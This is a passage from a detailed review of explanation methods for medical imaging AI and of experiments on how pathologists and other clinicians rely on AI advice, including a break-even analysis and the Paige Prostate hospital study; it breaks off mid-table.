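Suppose a tiny network scores a two-pixel image as 3 × the first pixel + 1 × the second. Its gradient map is (3, 1), so the first pixel is brighter. If the weights are scrambled to 0.5 and 2, the second pixel becomes brighter. The map should change in this way, but one that merely traced the image's outlines would stay the same. Another version of the check trains a new network on images with shuffled labels, so it has nothing medical to learn, and the maps should change here too.

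*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, one of the five Augsburg methods, among those whose maps did not depend on the network's weights or training data. But the result of this check can vary with the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used constructed images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and the plain saliency map passed.

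Passing a check of whether a heat map depends on the network's weights proves little. The accidentally inverted Augsburg map did depend on them, so it would probably have passed, but a deletion test should have revealed the inversion.

### The argument against plausibility

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that developers should not choose or improve explanation methods by how convincing people find them. It compares an explanation method to a telescope or microscope, which lets people see something hidden. A microscope that showed only what biologists expected would be a bad one. Since a network may reach the same answer as a doctor for different reasons, the doctor's reasons can't be used to judge whether an explanation of the network is correct.

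The main practical concern is misleading explanations, the paper's term for plausible explanations of wrong predictions. If developers pick the method with the most plausible maps overall, its maps for wrong predictions will tend to look more plausible too. The researchers compared 16 methods on brain tumour scans and found that methods with more plausible maps on average also produced a larger share of misleading ones.

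Mehmood and colleagues sorted the test images in their blood cell study by whether the heat map and the prediction were each correct. The prediction was wrong but the map was in the right place in 1.8% of the images, and both were wrong in 0.6%. About three-quarters of the wrong predictions therefore had a map in the right place. This proportion is rough, because the figures imply an error rate of 2.4% instead of the reported 1%.

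The plausibility paper also proves that a doctor and an AI system together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone if plausibility has nothing to do with whether the AI is right. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *H* the doctor's. The doctor accepts a share *p* of the AI's right predictions and a share *q* of its wrong ones, and otherwise decides alone. The accuracy of the team is

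*A* × *p* + *H* × [*A* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *q*)]

Suppose *A* is 0.90 and *H* is 0.80. If the maps are equally plausible for right and wrong predictions, and the doctor accepts 70% of both, the team's accuracy is 0.87. This is an average of 0.90 and 0.80, weighted 70 to 30, so it cannot exceed 0.90 whatever the weights. If the doctor accepts 95% of the right predictions and only 40% of the wrong ones, the accuracy rises to 0.94. Making every map more convincing raises both *p* and *q*, but the team benefits from a difference between them. The formula assumes that the doctor is as accurate on the rejected cases as on all the others, which is optimistic because a case that is hard for the software may be hard for the doctor too.

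The argument also depends on people accepting predictions more readily when the map is plausible. The evidence comes from 35 neurosurgeons who each graded tumours on 25 brain scans. They gave a first opinion, then saw the AI's prediction with a heat map and made a final decision. They also rated how closely the map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 out of 10 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it didn't. But surgeons who already agreed with the AI may have found its map more convincing for that reason. The paper adjusts for how easy each scan was, but not for the surgeon's first opinion, and calls its evidence indirect.

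### The need for familiar features

The best reply is that experts can use only explanations they can relate to known tissue features. A pathologist cannot check a map of scattered pixels, even if it is perfectly faithful. Innani and colleagues point out that pathologists reason about features such as gland architecture and immune infiltration, not pixels. They argue that "clinical trust requires both" an effect on the prediction and a clinically meaningful explanation.

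The plausibility paper partly agrees. It accepts that plausible features make an explanation easier to understand, but argues that they aren't necessary. Its example is a network that identifies a bee by the flower beside it. A heat map on the flower is puzzling by itself, but with a caption that names the flower, anyone can see what the network did and that it was a bad way to recognise a bee. The explanation is understandable because flowers are familiar, even though no expert would have given the flower as a reason.

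This example seems decisive. The reply is a good reason to express explanations in terms that pathologists know, but not to score them by how often pathologists agree with them. If a network relies on the blue background of a smear, the most useful explanation is one that a haematologist understands at once and rejects. Developers should test faithfulness first and then ask experts whether the features the network used make medical sense. If they skip the first step, a low rating could mean either a bad map or a bad network.

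Plausibility could still help a pathologist catch errors if maps looked worse when the software was wrong, and the plausibility paper accepts it as a stand-in for usefulness only in that case. The blood cell maps might meet that condition, because they were much more diffuse for wrong predictions, averaging 0.79 on a scale from 0 (a single point) to 1 (evenly spread), against 0.44 for right ones. But diffuseness was closely tied to lower confidence in the software's predictions (a correlation of −0.91 between diffuseness and confidence), and the raters could already see the confidence on the screen, so the maps may have added little information.

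### From visual inspection to verification

In their August 2026 review for the MICCAI pathology group, Innani and colleagues call the move from visualisation to verification "the defining challenge" for explainable AI in pathology. They describe verification as showing that covering the highlighted region changes the prediction, that the model responds to features pathologists would recognise, and that its explanations stay consistent across hospitals, scanners and stains. They found only a few studies that examined all three together. They advise researchers to report at least one gradient-based method and one that alters the image, and to describe where the two disagree.

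The blood cell study falls well short of this standard. Mehmood and colleagues tested their software on a second collection of images, where it was 94% accurate, but the experts rated only maps from the first, and nobody covered up any highlighted regions.

Such gaps arise partly because the more faithful methods often take hours per slide and pathology has no shared set of images for comparing explanations, according to Innani and colleagues. They would therefore demand less for low-risk software, such as a program that pre-screens slides, than for high-risk uses. This seems sensible, although a developer who can't run the tests could also leave out the heat map.

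*SCALE* (2026) points out that even a faithful heat map mainly shows where the evidence lies, not which tissue features matter. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a heat map is a measurement, not an explanation. They define an explanation as a description in words of what the model does, precise enough to predict its output on new images. Researchers can test such a description and may find it false.

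They tested one for a published model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer. Earlier analyses had suggested that the model gives higher scores to poorly differentiated tumour and to tumour invading fat, and lower scores to well-differentiated tissue and organised immune cells. Schirris and colleagues built the model into a slide viewer, so that it calculated a new score whenever they moved a small window across the tissue. They looked for places where a slight shift would bring in the feature in question:

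| Feature entering the window | Predicted change in risk score | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Fall | Rise, and glands often scored very high elsewhere |
| Lymphocytes | Fall | Rise here, though often low scores elsewhere |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | Rise | Rise, very consistently |

The observations contradicted two of the three claims. The result for the glands is more worrying, because a slide with little tumour and much healthy tissue might receive too high a score. A pathologist who saw only a heat map highlighting the glands might have assumed that the glands were lowering the risk.

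The method needs no artificial holes, since every window shows real tissue, and a pathologist could use it without programming. However, shifting the window also removes tissue at the other edge, and that loss might have changed the score. The researchers also chose the places while watching the scores, so they could have found striking exceptions to a general rule. A fairer test would have one person choose the windows without seeing the scores and another record the results.

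Schirris and colleagues also tried to measure how good an explanation is. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that is now outdated, describe 132 patches of tissue, then use each description and a given explanation to predict whether the risk model had scored the patch high or low. They calculated the probability that its predictions ranked a randomly chosen high-scoring patch above a low-scoring one, where 0.5 is guesswork. A nonsense explanation about cows and camels reached 0.55. The detailed explanation and a crude one, which said only that tumour cells raise the score and lymphocytes lower it, both reached 0.62. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation reached 0.79 and the crude one 0.77. The test can distinguish a sensible explanation from a nonsensical one, but it couldn't show that the extra detail was useful.

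Pathologists could take the same test in place of the language model. This would be a prediction task like the one suggested for the sheep study.

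## Experiments that measured diagnoses when the AI was wrong

A pathologist who can predict the software's output may still accept it when it is wrong. Automation bias means replacing one's own correct answer with a wrong one from the AI. The opposite error, under-reliance, means keeping a wrong answer when the AI has given the correct one. A pathologist who relies on the AI appropriately avoids both errors. To measure this, researchers need the correct answer, the AI's answer, and the answer the pathologist would have given without the AI. Teams at Stanford, in Ingolstadt and at UCLA have collected all three. Their software displayed explanations, but no team varied the explanation separately from the AI's answer, so their results concern AI assistance as a whole.

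### Liver cancer with and without an assistant

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) tested software that distinguishes the two most common cancers arising in the liver, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. The first resembles liver cells and the second resembles bile ducts, but even specialists can find them hard to tell apart. The distinction affects treatment because a liver transplant is an accepted option for hepatocellular carcinoma but is often ruled out for cholangiocarcinoma.

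Eleven pathologists at Stanford read 80 whole-slide images, 40 of each cancer, in two sessions at least two weeks apart. They had the assistant for half of the slides in the first session and the other half in the second, so everyone diagnosed every slide once with it and once without. To use it, they cut out one or more patches of tumour and uploaded them. The software returned a probability for each cancer and heat maps of the tissue most consistent with each diagnosis.

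The pathologists' accuracy was 89.8% without the assistant and 91.4% with it. This difference, 14 diagnoses out of 880, could be due to chance. Kiani and colleagues also report a significant improvement among nine of the pathologists, after excluding two who did not fit their categories of experience. Those two were the only group whose accuracy was lower with the assistant (93.1%) than without it (96.9%), so excluding them made the assistant look better.

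The average difference was small because the assistant helped pathologists when the software was right but misled them when it was wrong. The software was right for 741 of the 880 combinations of pathologist and slide (about 84%). In those, the odds of a correct diagnosis (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were 4.3 times as high with the assistant as without it. In the other 139, they were about a quarter as high. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about 50 more correct diagnoses with the assistant when the software was right and about 36 fewer when it was wrong.

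The researchers also compared accuracy by tumour grade. Grade 3 tumours are the hardest because they look least like the tissue they came from.

| Tumour grade | Without the assistant, all slides | With the assistant, AI right | With the assistant, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

With only two possible answers, 31% is worse than guessing. The assistant may not have caused all of that drop, because the first column includes every slide, and slides that mislead the software are probably harder for pathologists too. The odds avoid this problem because they compare the same pathologists on the same slides. The assistant's errors also reduced the accuracy of the specialists in digestive diseases, who diagnose these cancers in their daily work.

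These results don't show how the heat maps affected diagnoses, because the heat maps always appeared with the probabilities. They may have led some pathologists to accept a wrong answer and others to reject it. A third reading with only the probabilities would have separated the effect of the heat maps from that of the probabilities. The pathologists also had no clinical history or additional stains, which in practice might have exposed some of the software's errors.

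### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

Before ordering a genetic test on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, the test can miss a mutation. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, make this estimate for 20 images of tissue regions. They first worked unaided, then repeated the task with AI at least two weeks later. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen, and the image blurred after three-quarters of the time. The AI was a real cell detector, highly accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

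With AI assistance, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. The researchers also examined a threshold of 25%, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, participants had switched to the AI's side of this threshold. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

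The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but these switches did more harm than good. Both can be true because an estimate can move closer to the true value and still cross the cutoff. Suppose the true value is 24%, and a pathologist first estimates 5%, then 26% after seeing the AI's estimate of 30%. The error shrinks from 19 points to 2, but the sample is now on the wrong side of the cutoff.

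Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 cases of automation bias by all 560 estimates and report a rate of 7%. This makes the problem look smaller than it is, because automation bias could occur only where the participant had been right and the AI was wrong. The paper does not report how many such estimates there were, but if there were 140, participants would have given up a correct answer in 27% of them.

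Some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 23% one week might estimate 27% two weeks later without any help, and if the AI's estimate also happened to be above 25%, the change would count as automation bias. A second unaided round would have shown how often this happens. It would also have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of practice, since everyone did the unaided round first.

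The team published two further analyses of the same experiment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on later estimates. If *w* is the weight a person gives to the AI, then

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and revises to 28% has given the AI a weight of 0.4, and the revised estimate crosses the 25% line. In a regression across the experiment, the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44 and the participants' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

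A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better one. But participants still moved towards the AI's number, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own, which is worrying. The regression probably overstates the AI's influence, because the AI's number and a pathologist's second estimate both reflect the same tissue and would tend to agree even if the pathologist had never seen the AI's number.

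Automation bias was equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in each condition. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues infer from this difference that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but chance could easily produce it with so few cases and such widely scattered errors (standard deviations of about 21 and 17 points).

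Confidence is a poor guide to whether the AI helped participants diagnose correctly. Their average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the AI, which a survey might record as a benefit, but they also relied more on the AI when they were more confident in their AI-assisted answers. More experienced participants and those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on it less.

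The other analysis, in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), tested for confirmation bias. It examined whether participants trusted a wrong AI estimate more when it resembled their own wrong estimate. When the two estimates were within 15 points of each other, the AI's had a weight of 0.60 and the participant's own had a weight of 0.25. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Average confidence was also higher when the two estimates were close (3.87 against 3.24).

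The confidence result is plausible, since agreement is reassuring even when both parties are wrong. The weights are harder to trust, because when the two numbers are nearly the same, a regression can hardly separate their effects on the participant's answer. The researchers also kept only the matching cases in which the final answer was wrong in the same direction, which excludes anyone who resisted the AI and got it right.

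Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure weakens confirmation bias. Without the countdown, 65% of the gap between the first estimate and the AI's number remained in the final answer, compared with 56% with the countdown. But people who follow the AI more under pressure will close more of the gap whether or not it confirms what they thought. The difference looks like the same increase in reliance rather than a separate effect, and Rosbach and colleagues themselves suggest that automation bias may explain it.

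In every AI-assisted estimate, the screen also showed two prototypes, the tumour cell and the normal cell that the software had detected with the most confidence. Participants could switch on coloured dots that marked all the detected cells. The researchers acknowledge that the prototypes may have increased trust and therefore bias. The experiment can't test this because nobody saw the AI's number without the prototypes.

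### Majority votes and explanations left unopened

In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the UCLA team behind xPath and NaviPath used a more suitable denominator. Thirty-two participants, including ten residents and four medical students, looked for mitoses in 48 images of meningiomas. They worked unaided first and with AI about three months later. The researchers calculated two proportions:

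relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected / all wrong answers that the AI could have corrected

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all right answers that the AI contradicted

The averages were 0.78 and 0.74, so when participants were initially right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer about a quarter of the time. The Ingolstadt experiment used a different task, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show how much a figure such as 7% depends on its denominator.

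Gu and colleagues then combined the answers of three participants by majority vote. The idea is that if one pathologist accepts a false detection, the other two can outvote the mistake. Relative AI reliance rose to 0.85 and relative self-reliance to 0.96. The second increase is larger than voting alone should produce. If each of three people independently gives up a right answer with probability 0.265, the majority does so with probability

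3 × 0.265² × 0.735 + 0.265³ = 0.17

which would give a self-reliance of 0.83. The rest may come from a change in the cases counted, because the group's first answer was also a majority vote, and cells that most people identify correctly unaided are probably easier. The statistical tests also treat 100 random groups as independent, although the researchers drew them from the same few people, so the *p*-values are too small.

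Voting by three people raised precision from 0.82 to 0.90 and recall from 0.82 to 0.84, but neither increase was significant. The AI alone had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.84, so the average participant would have done better on both measures by accepting all its answers. After the first round, participants received personal reports on their errors, which they could consult for two weeks. Some corrections in the second round may therefore reflect what they had learned rather than the AI's advice.

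Participants rarely used the AI's explanations. They could right-click any detection to open a card with a saliency map, two confidence scores, the probable stage of cell division and ten similar examples. The 29 participants who used the AI opened the card for an average of 14.5% of its detections, and 14 of them never opened it. The others looked at it for about four seconds each time.

This still isn't an experiment on explanations, because participants decided when to open the card. If they opened it mainly for doubtful cells, their accuracy on those cells would look poor even if the card had helped. To measure its effect, the researchers would have had to make the card available for a random half of the detections.

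### Changing the explanation in blood cells, chest X-rays and skin

Researchers outside whole-slide pathology have come closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. Their study designs could transfer to tissue slides, but their results do not transfer directly, because a pathologist has far more to search on a slide and often has more than one sign to weigh.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts nine images of single blood cells, each with the software's prediction and an uncertainty score. The experts first said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the cell that made the software uncertain, and said whether it had changed their confidence.

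Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. The experts gave these answers before seeing the explanation, so the answers aren't evidence against it. They don't demonstrate automation bias either, because the experts never classified the cells unaided and might have made the same mistakes. The result also doesn't show how much the uncertainty score helped, because every prediction was shown with one.

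After the explanation, the experts' confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones that the software had marked as uncertain. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the most dangerous kind, the effect was mixed, and confidence rose in four of the 15 responses. The experts said that in those cases the explanation matched their own doubts about the cell. Explaining why the software is uncertain might therefore make a wrong answer more believable, but with five experts this is only a possibility. A second look might also have changed their minds without any explanation. Wang and colleagues did not ask for a new classification.

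*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stronger experiment with chest X-rays. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read such images, but not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, and for each image the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 images, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The AI was right for 70% of the images. Three radiologists had established whether each suggestion was correct and rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

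Accuracy over all the images did not differ significantly among the four conditions, but differences appeared when right and wrong AI suggestions were analyzed separately. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only the written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The worst case was a wrong suggestion with a largely correct text, such as one that describes a real shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. Participants then agreed with the AI about 10 points more often than without an explanation.

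Yet participants ranked the AI with written explanations first on average and the AI with heat maps last, behind the AI with no explanation. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although both were equally accurate. Anyone choosing between these displays by questionnaire would have picked written explanations, which did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

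Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when the heat map and the AI's suggestion differed in quality, such as when a good map accompanied a wrong finding or a poor map accompanied a correct one. Explanations also slowed participants down, from 36 seconds per image with no explanation to 43 seconds with both kinds.

A study of skin images, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, suggests that the effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions using an AI's answer, either alone or with a language model's written explanation or similar images. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% with the written explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone. When the AI was right, the written explanations improved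 their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other displays did.

The physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the answer alone, but the difference was not significant. However, DHInsights reports that with explanations, the physicians' confidence better indicated whether they were right, which helps if those who are unsure then seek a second opinion. Pathologists are more like the physicians than the lay people, but the Stanford results show that specialists can also follow a wrong answer, at least when they have little other information.

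### The break-even point

An explanation that makes people follow the AI more closely will help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose pathologists using an AI tool achieve these accuracies with and without an explanation (the figures are invented):

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Total if the AI is right 90% of the time | Total if the AI is right 70% of the time |
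|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 92% | 60% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| AI's answer with explanation | 96% | 45% | 90.9% | 80.7% |

If the AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the explanation changes total accuracy by

0.04*p* − 0.15(1 − *p*) = 0.19*p* − 0.15

The explanation's expected gain and loss cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time (*p* = 0.15/0.19). In general, the break-even point is the loss when the AI is wrong divided by the sum of that loss and the gain when it is right. Here the loss is almost four times the gain, so the AI has to be right almost four times as often as it is wrong before the explanation helps overall.

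The same explanation can therefore be useful in one hospital and harmful in another. If the AI is right 90% of the time on the scanner its developers used and 70% of the time on a different scanner, the explanation adds 2.1 points at the first hospital and subtracts 1.7 at the second. Pathologists at both hospitals might like it equally well, because even at 70% they mostly see the explanation support a right answer.

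With the rough figures above, this calculation gives a break-even point of about 80% for the whole assistant in the liver study. The software was right only slightly more often, 84% of the time, which would explain why the average gain was so small despite large effects in both directions.

Total accuracy also weights all errors equally. If the mistakes that the explanation causes are twice as harmful as those it prevents, perhaps because they are missed cancers instead of false alarms, the break-even point rises to 0.30/0.34, or 88%. Using no AI is also an option. If the same pathologists were 85% accurate without it, then at 70% they would do better to switch the tool off than to use either of its displays.

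### Crossing the explanation with the AI's correctness

To estimate the four accuracies in such a table, researchers need pathologists to diagnose cases with and without the explanation, including enough cases on which the AI is wrong. The liver study lacked a condition without the explanation, and the Augsburg study lacked cases on which the AI was wrong. If a study includes all four combinations but reports only overall accuracy, its result holds for only one value of *p*.

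Pathologists must see the same AI answer with and without the explanation. Half of the pathologists should see a given case with the explanation and half without it, and each pathologist should see explanations for half of the cases. Then a strict pathologist or a difficult case affects both conditions equally, and nobody has to diagnose the same case twice. The wrong answers should be real errors by the AI, shown with the explanations the software produced for them, since an invented error might come with an unusually good or bad heat map.

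Readers and cases both have to count as random samples. Hospitals want to know what will happen with other pathologists and other slides, not just with those in the study. The following model does this, with *E* equal to 1 if the explanation is present and *R* equal to 1 if the AI is right:

log-odds(correct diagnosis) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*E* + *b*₂*R* + *b*₃(*E* × *R*) + reader + case + reader's response to the explanation + case's response to the explanation

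The effect of the explanation is *b*₁ when the AI is wrong (−0.61 in the invented example) and *b*₁ + *b*₃ when it is right (+0.74). The reader and case terms account for differences in readers' skill and cases' difficulty, as in Kayser and colleagues' model. The last two terms account for some pathologists being more easily persuaded than others and some heat maps being more misleading than others.

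The last term matters most for the size of the study. Suppose the true effect when the AI is wrong is a loss of 15 points, as in the example, but varies with a standard deviation of 5 points between readers and 15 points between cases. The variance of the estimated effect is then approximately

0.05²/readers + 0.15²/wrong cases + (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55)/diagnoses per condition

With only four wrong cases, the standard error would be at least 7.5 points even with an unlimited number of pathologists, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 15 points on either side of the estimate. With 30 pathologists and 30 wrong cases, there are 450 diagnoses per condition and the standard error is 4.4 points. A study of that size has about a 93% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level.

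The gain of 4 points when the AI is right is harder to detect. If it varies less, with standard deviations of 2 points between readers and 5 between cases, the same 30 readers would need about 60 cases where the AI is right for an 85% chance of detecting it. The whole study would then have 90 cases and 2,700 diagnoses. That is a lot of work, but on a similar scale to the 1,760 diagnoses that Kiani and colleagues collected from 11 pathologists.

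Having participants also read the cases without the AI, some weeks earlier or later, would show whether the tool is worth using and which errors come from automation bias. Half of them should do the unaided reading first, to balance the effect of practice. Pathologists could also rate the explanation after each case, before learning the correct diagnosis. If they rated it as highly when it misled them as when it helped, their ratings would not help decide whether to display it.

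In this design the AI is wrong in a third of the cases, far more often than a hospital should accept. Researchers can correct the total by putting the tool's real accuracy into the break-even formula, but they can't correct for how pathologists adapt to the error rate. Pathologists who see an error in every third case will probably check the AI more carefully than those who see one a week, so the experiment may underestimate the harm that a persuasive explanation does in routine work.

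## Surveys and clinical outcomes compared in three English hospitals

The Articulate Pro study followed a commercial AI tool through routine work at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. Its results appeared in May 2026 in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. In routine work nobody knows the correct diagnosis in advance, so the researchers assessed the tool by measuring changed diagnoses, reporting times and laboratory tests. They also asked the pathologists what they thought of it. The pathologists' opinions agree with some of the measurements and seem to contradict others.

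### Paige Prostate and the four phases

The study tested two parts of Paige Prostate. One labels each slide as suspicious for cancer or not, and puts a crosshair on the most suspicious spot. The other estimates the amount of tumour and its Gleason grade, fades out tissue it classifies as benign, and marks where it detects each Gleason pattern. The crosshair is a simple explanation because it shows which tissue most supports the label. But pathologists always received the label and the highlighted areas together, so the study can't show what the highlighting contributed.

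The researchers introduced the tool in stages:

| Phase | What the pathologists did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported biopsies without AI | 564 |
| 2 | Practised the phase 3 procedure | 48 |
| 3 | Completed a report, then opened the AI results and resolved any disagreement | 397 |
| 4 | Consulted the AI whenever they wanted while reporting | 604 |

Of the 1,613 cases, 1,049 involved AI. The paper labels the hospitals A, B and C but does not identify which is which. Hospital C stopped phase 3 after 11 cases because the paperwork and mandatory reviews took too long, so the phase 3 results cover 386 cases from hospitals A and B. All 11 pathologists were specialists in urological disease.

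The British government funded the study. Two of the authors worked for Paige, the manufacturer, which helped to design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data. The study's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), lists a Paige employee as the scientific contact. The researchers submitted the entry two months after the first patient's enrolment date. Pathologists' experience of the tool is a secondary outcome in the entry but part of the primary outcome in the paper.

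### Twenty-one changed reports

Phase 3 provides the most direct evidence about diagnosis because the pathologists had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's results. If the AI disagreed about whether a case contained suspicious tissue, or about its highest Grade Group, the pathologist had to order an extra stain or ask a colleague. Grade Groups condense Gleason scores into five levels, from 1 (pattern 3 only) to 5. The researchers ignored disagreements between groups 4 and 5, which rarely affect the immediate choice of treatment.

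The pathologists reviewed 158 of the 386 cases, including 16 that the rules did not require, and 21 reports changed (5.4% of all cases). Nineteen of the changes were to the Grade Group. The other two were to benign diagnoses, one of which became cancer and the other "atypical small acinar proliferation" (ASAP), a category for small areas that look suspicious but aren't enough to diagnose cancer.

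Panels of pathologists and cancer doctors judged that five of the changes (1.3% of the 386 cases; 95% confidence interval about 0.4% to 3%) could have affected the patient's management. In one of the five cases, a lower grade made monitoring an option, but the patient chose treatment.

The changed reports were not necessarily more accurate, because the colleague who gave the second opinion could see both the first pathologist's grade and the AI's, and no independent panel checked the result. Of the 19 changed grades, twelve rose and seven fell, and only nine ended at the grade the AI had proposed. In two cases the first pathologist had chosen group 3 and the AI group 4, but the final grade was group 2. In another, both had chosen group 4, but the final grade was group 3.

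The AI therefore mainly prompted a second look, which often changes a Gleason grade even without AI. When the study's pathologists graded the same cases at the outset, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.63. Second opinions on 158 cases chosen at random would presumably have changed some reports too. The researchers could have measured this by also sending colleagues a random sample of cases on which the pathologist and the AI agreed. If fewer of those reports had changed, that would have shown that the AI could pick out the cases most in need of review.

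In the case that changed from benign to cancer, the first diagnosis was wrong partly because the pathologist was expecting the AI's help. The pathologist had already noticed the tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain to make sure, but waited to see whether the AI would flag it, which it did. The study counts this as a change due to AI, although without the AI the pathologist might well have ordered the stain and found the cancer. By contrast, the researchers suggest that some pathologists may have examined cases more carefully in phase 3 to avoid being corrected by the AI, which would have left it fewer errors to find.

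An earlier experiment with the same product found a larger benefit. In *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence augmented pathology diagnosis*, 18 pathologists, only two of whom were specialists in this field, read 610 slides without AI and then immediately reread them with it. Their sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%, according to *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review from October 2026. The specialists in the English hospitals probably had less room for improvement. They also diagnosed whole cases, usually with several slides each, so if they missed a cancer on one slide, they could still find it on another.

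### Turnaround times and extra stains

The researchers compared phase 4 with phase 1 to measure the effect on workflow. Turnaround time is the number of hours from a biopsy's arrival in the laboratory to the signed report. The extra stains are immunohistochemical stains, which use antibodies to help distinguish cancer from benign glands.

| Hospital | Mean turnaround, phase 1 | Mean turnaround, phase 4 | Adjusted change (95% interval) | Cases with extra stains, phase 1 | Cases with extra stains, phase 4 |
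|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 163 h | 131 h | −30 h (−41 to −20) | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| B | 134 h | 140 h | +6 h (−8 to +21) | 25.7% | 14.0% |
| C | 303 h | 274 h | −29 h (−61 to +3) | 40.0% | 20.7% |

Only hospital A had a statistically significant reduction in turnaround time. It had built the AI into its laboratory information system, whereas pathologists at the other two hospitals opened it through separate software. At hospital B, a second pathologist re-reports every case in time for a scheduled clinical meeting, so faster reading might not produce an earlier report. Turnaround time also includes nights, weekends and time in a queue, so a saving of 30 hours does not mean 30 hours less work.

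Before the study, all the specialists whom Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) consulted about Paige Prostate thought it could speed up results for patients, according to NICE's *Expert comments*. The researchers suggest that cutting turnaround by a day could save British patients 100,000 days of waiting a year, but this figure assumes that every hospital would do about as well as hospital A. MedTech Spectrum's *Tempus Highlights AI's Role in Improving Prostate Biopsy Reporting Accuracy*, a report on the company whose products now include Paige Prostate, also reports faster turnaround in its summary without mentioning hospital B.

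The reduction in extra stains is more convincing because it was significant at all three hospitals. Overall, the share of cases with extra stains fell from 36% to 21%. If each hospital had continued at its phase 1 rate, about 90 more of the 604 patients in phase 4 would have had them.

A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the AI caused the reduction, since other changes between the phases could have contributed. At hospital C, two of the four pathologists in phase 4 had not taken part in phase 1. The proportion of patients whose MRI scan had the highest suspicion score also rose from 30% to 40%, with an increase at every hospital. Large, obvious tumours may need fewer extra stains, and the researchers adjusted only for the final diagnosis (benign, ASAP or cancer), not for the MRI score.

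That difference is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. Suppose, as an extreme case, that patients with the highest score never needed extra stains. For 36% of all patients in phase 1 to have had stains, about 52% of the other 70% must have had them. At the same rate among the other 60% of patients in phase 4, 31% of all patients would have had stains, well above the observed 21%.

Pathologists may also have learned to manage with fewer stains by reviewing disagreements in phase 3, but hospital C had almost no phase 3 and still had the largest proportional reduction. The hospitals started at different times, so a single national event is a less likely cause. The AI probably accounts for much of the reduction, although its exact share is unknown.

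Running both methods during the same period would remove most of this uncertainty. A Dutch trial of the same product, *Prospective clinical implementation of Paige Prostate Detect artificial intelligence assistance*, allocated patients biweekly to an AI group or a control group, so changes over time should have affected both groups about equally. However, pathologists used extra stains in the control group as standard procedure, so some of the stains the AI appeared to avoid may have been unnecessary even without it.

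### Eight pathologists' opinions

Eight of the 11 pathologists completed the final survey. Each had reported at least 50 biopsies with the AI, so they knew the tool well, unlike many respondents in general surveys about AI. But the researchers describe them as a self-selected group with an interest in AI. Ten of the paper's authors had reported cases for the study, so most of the respondents must have been co-authors. Two of the investigators wrote the questions.

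| Topic | Opinions of the eight | Measurement |
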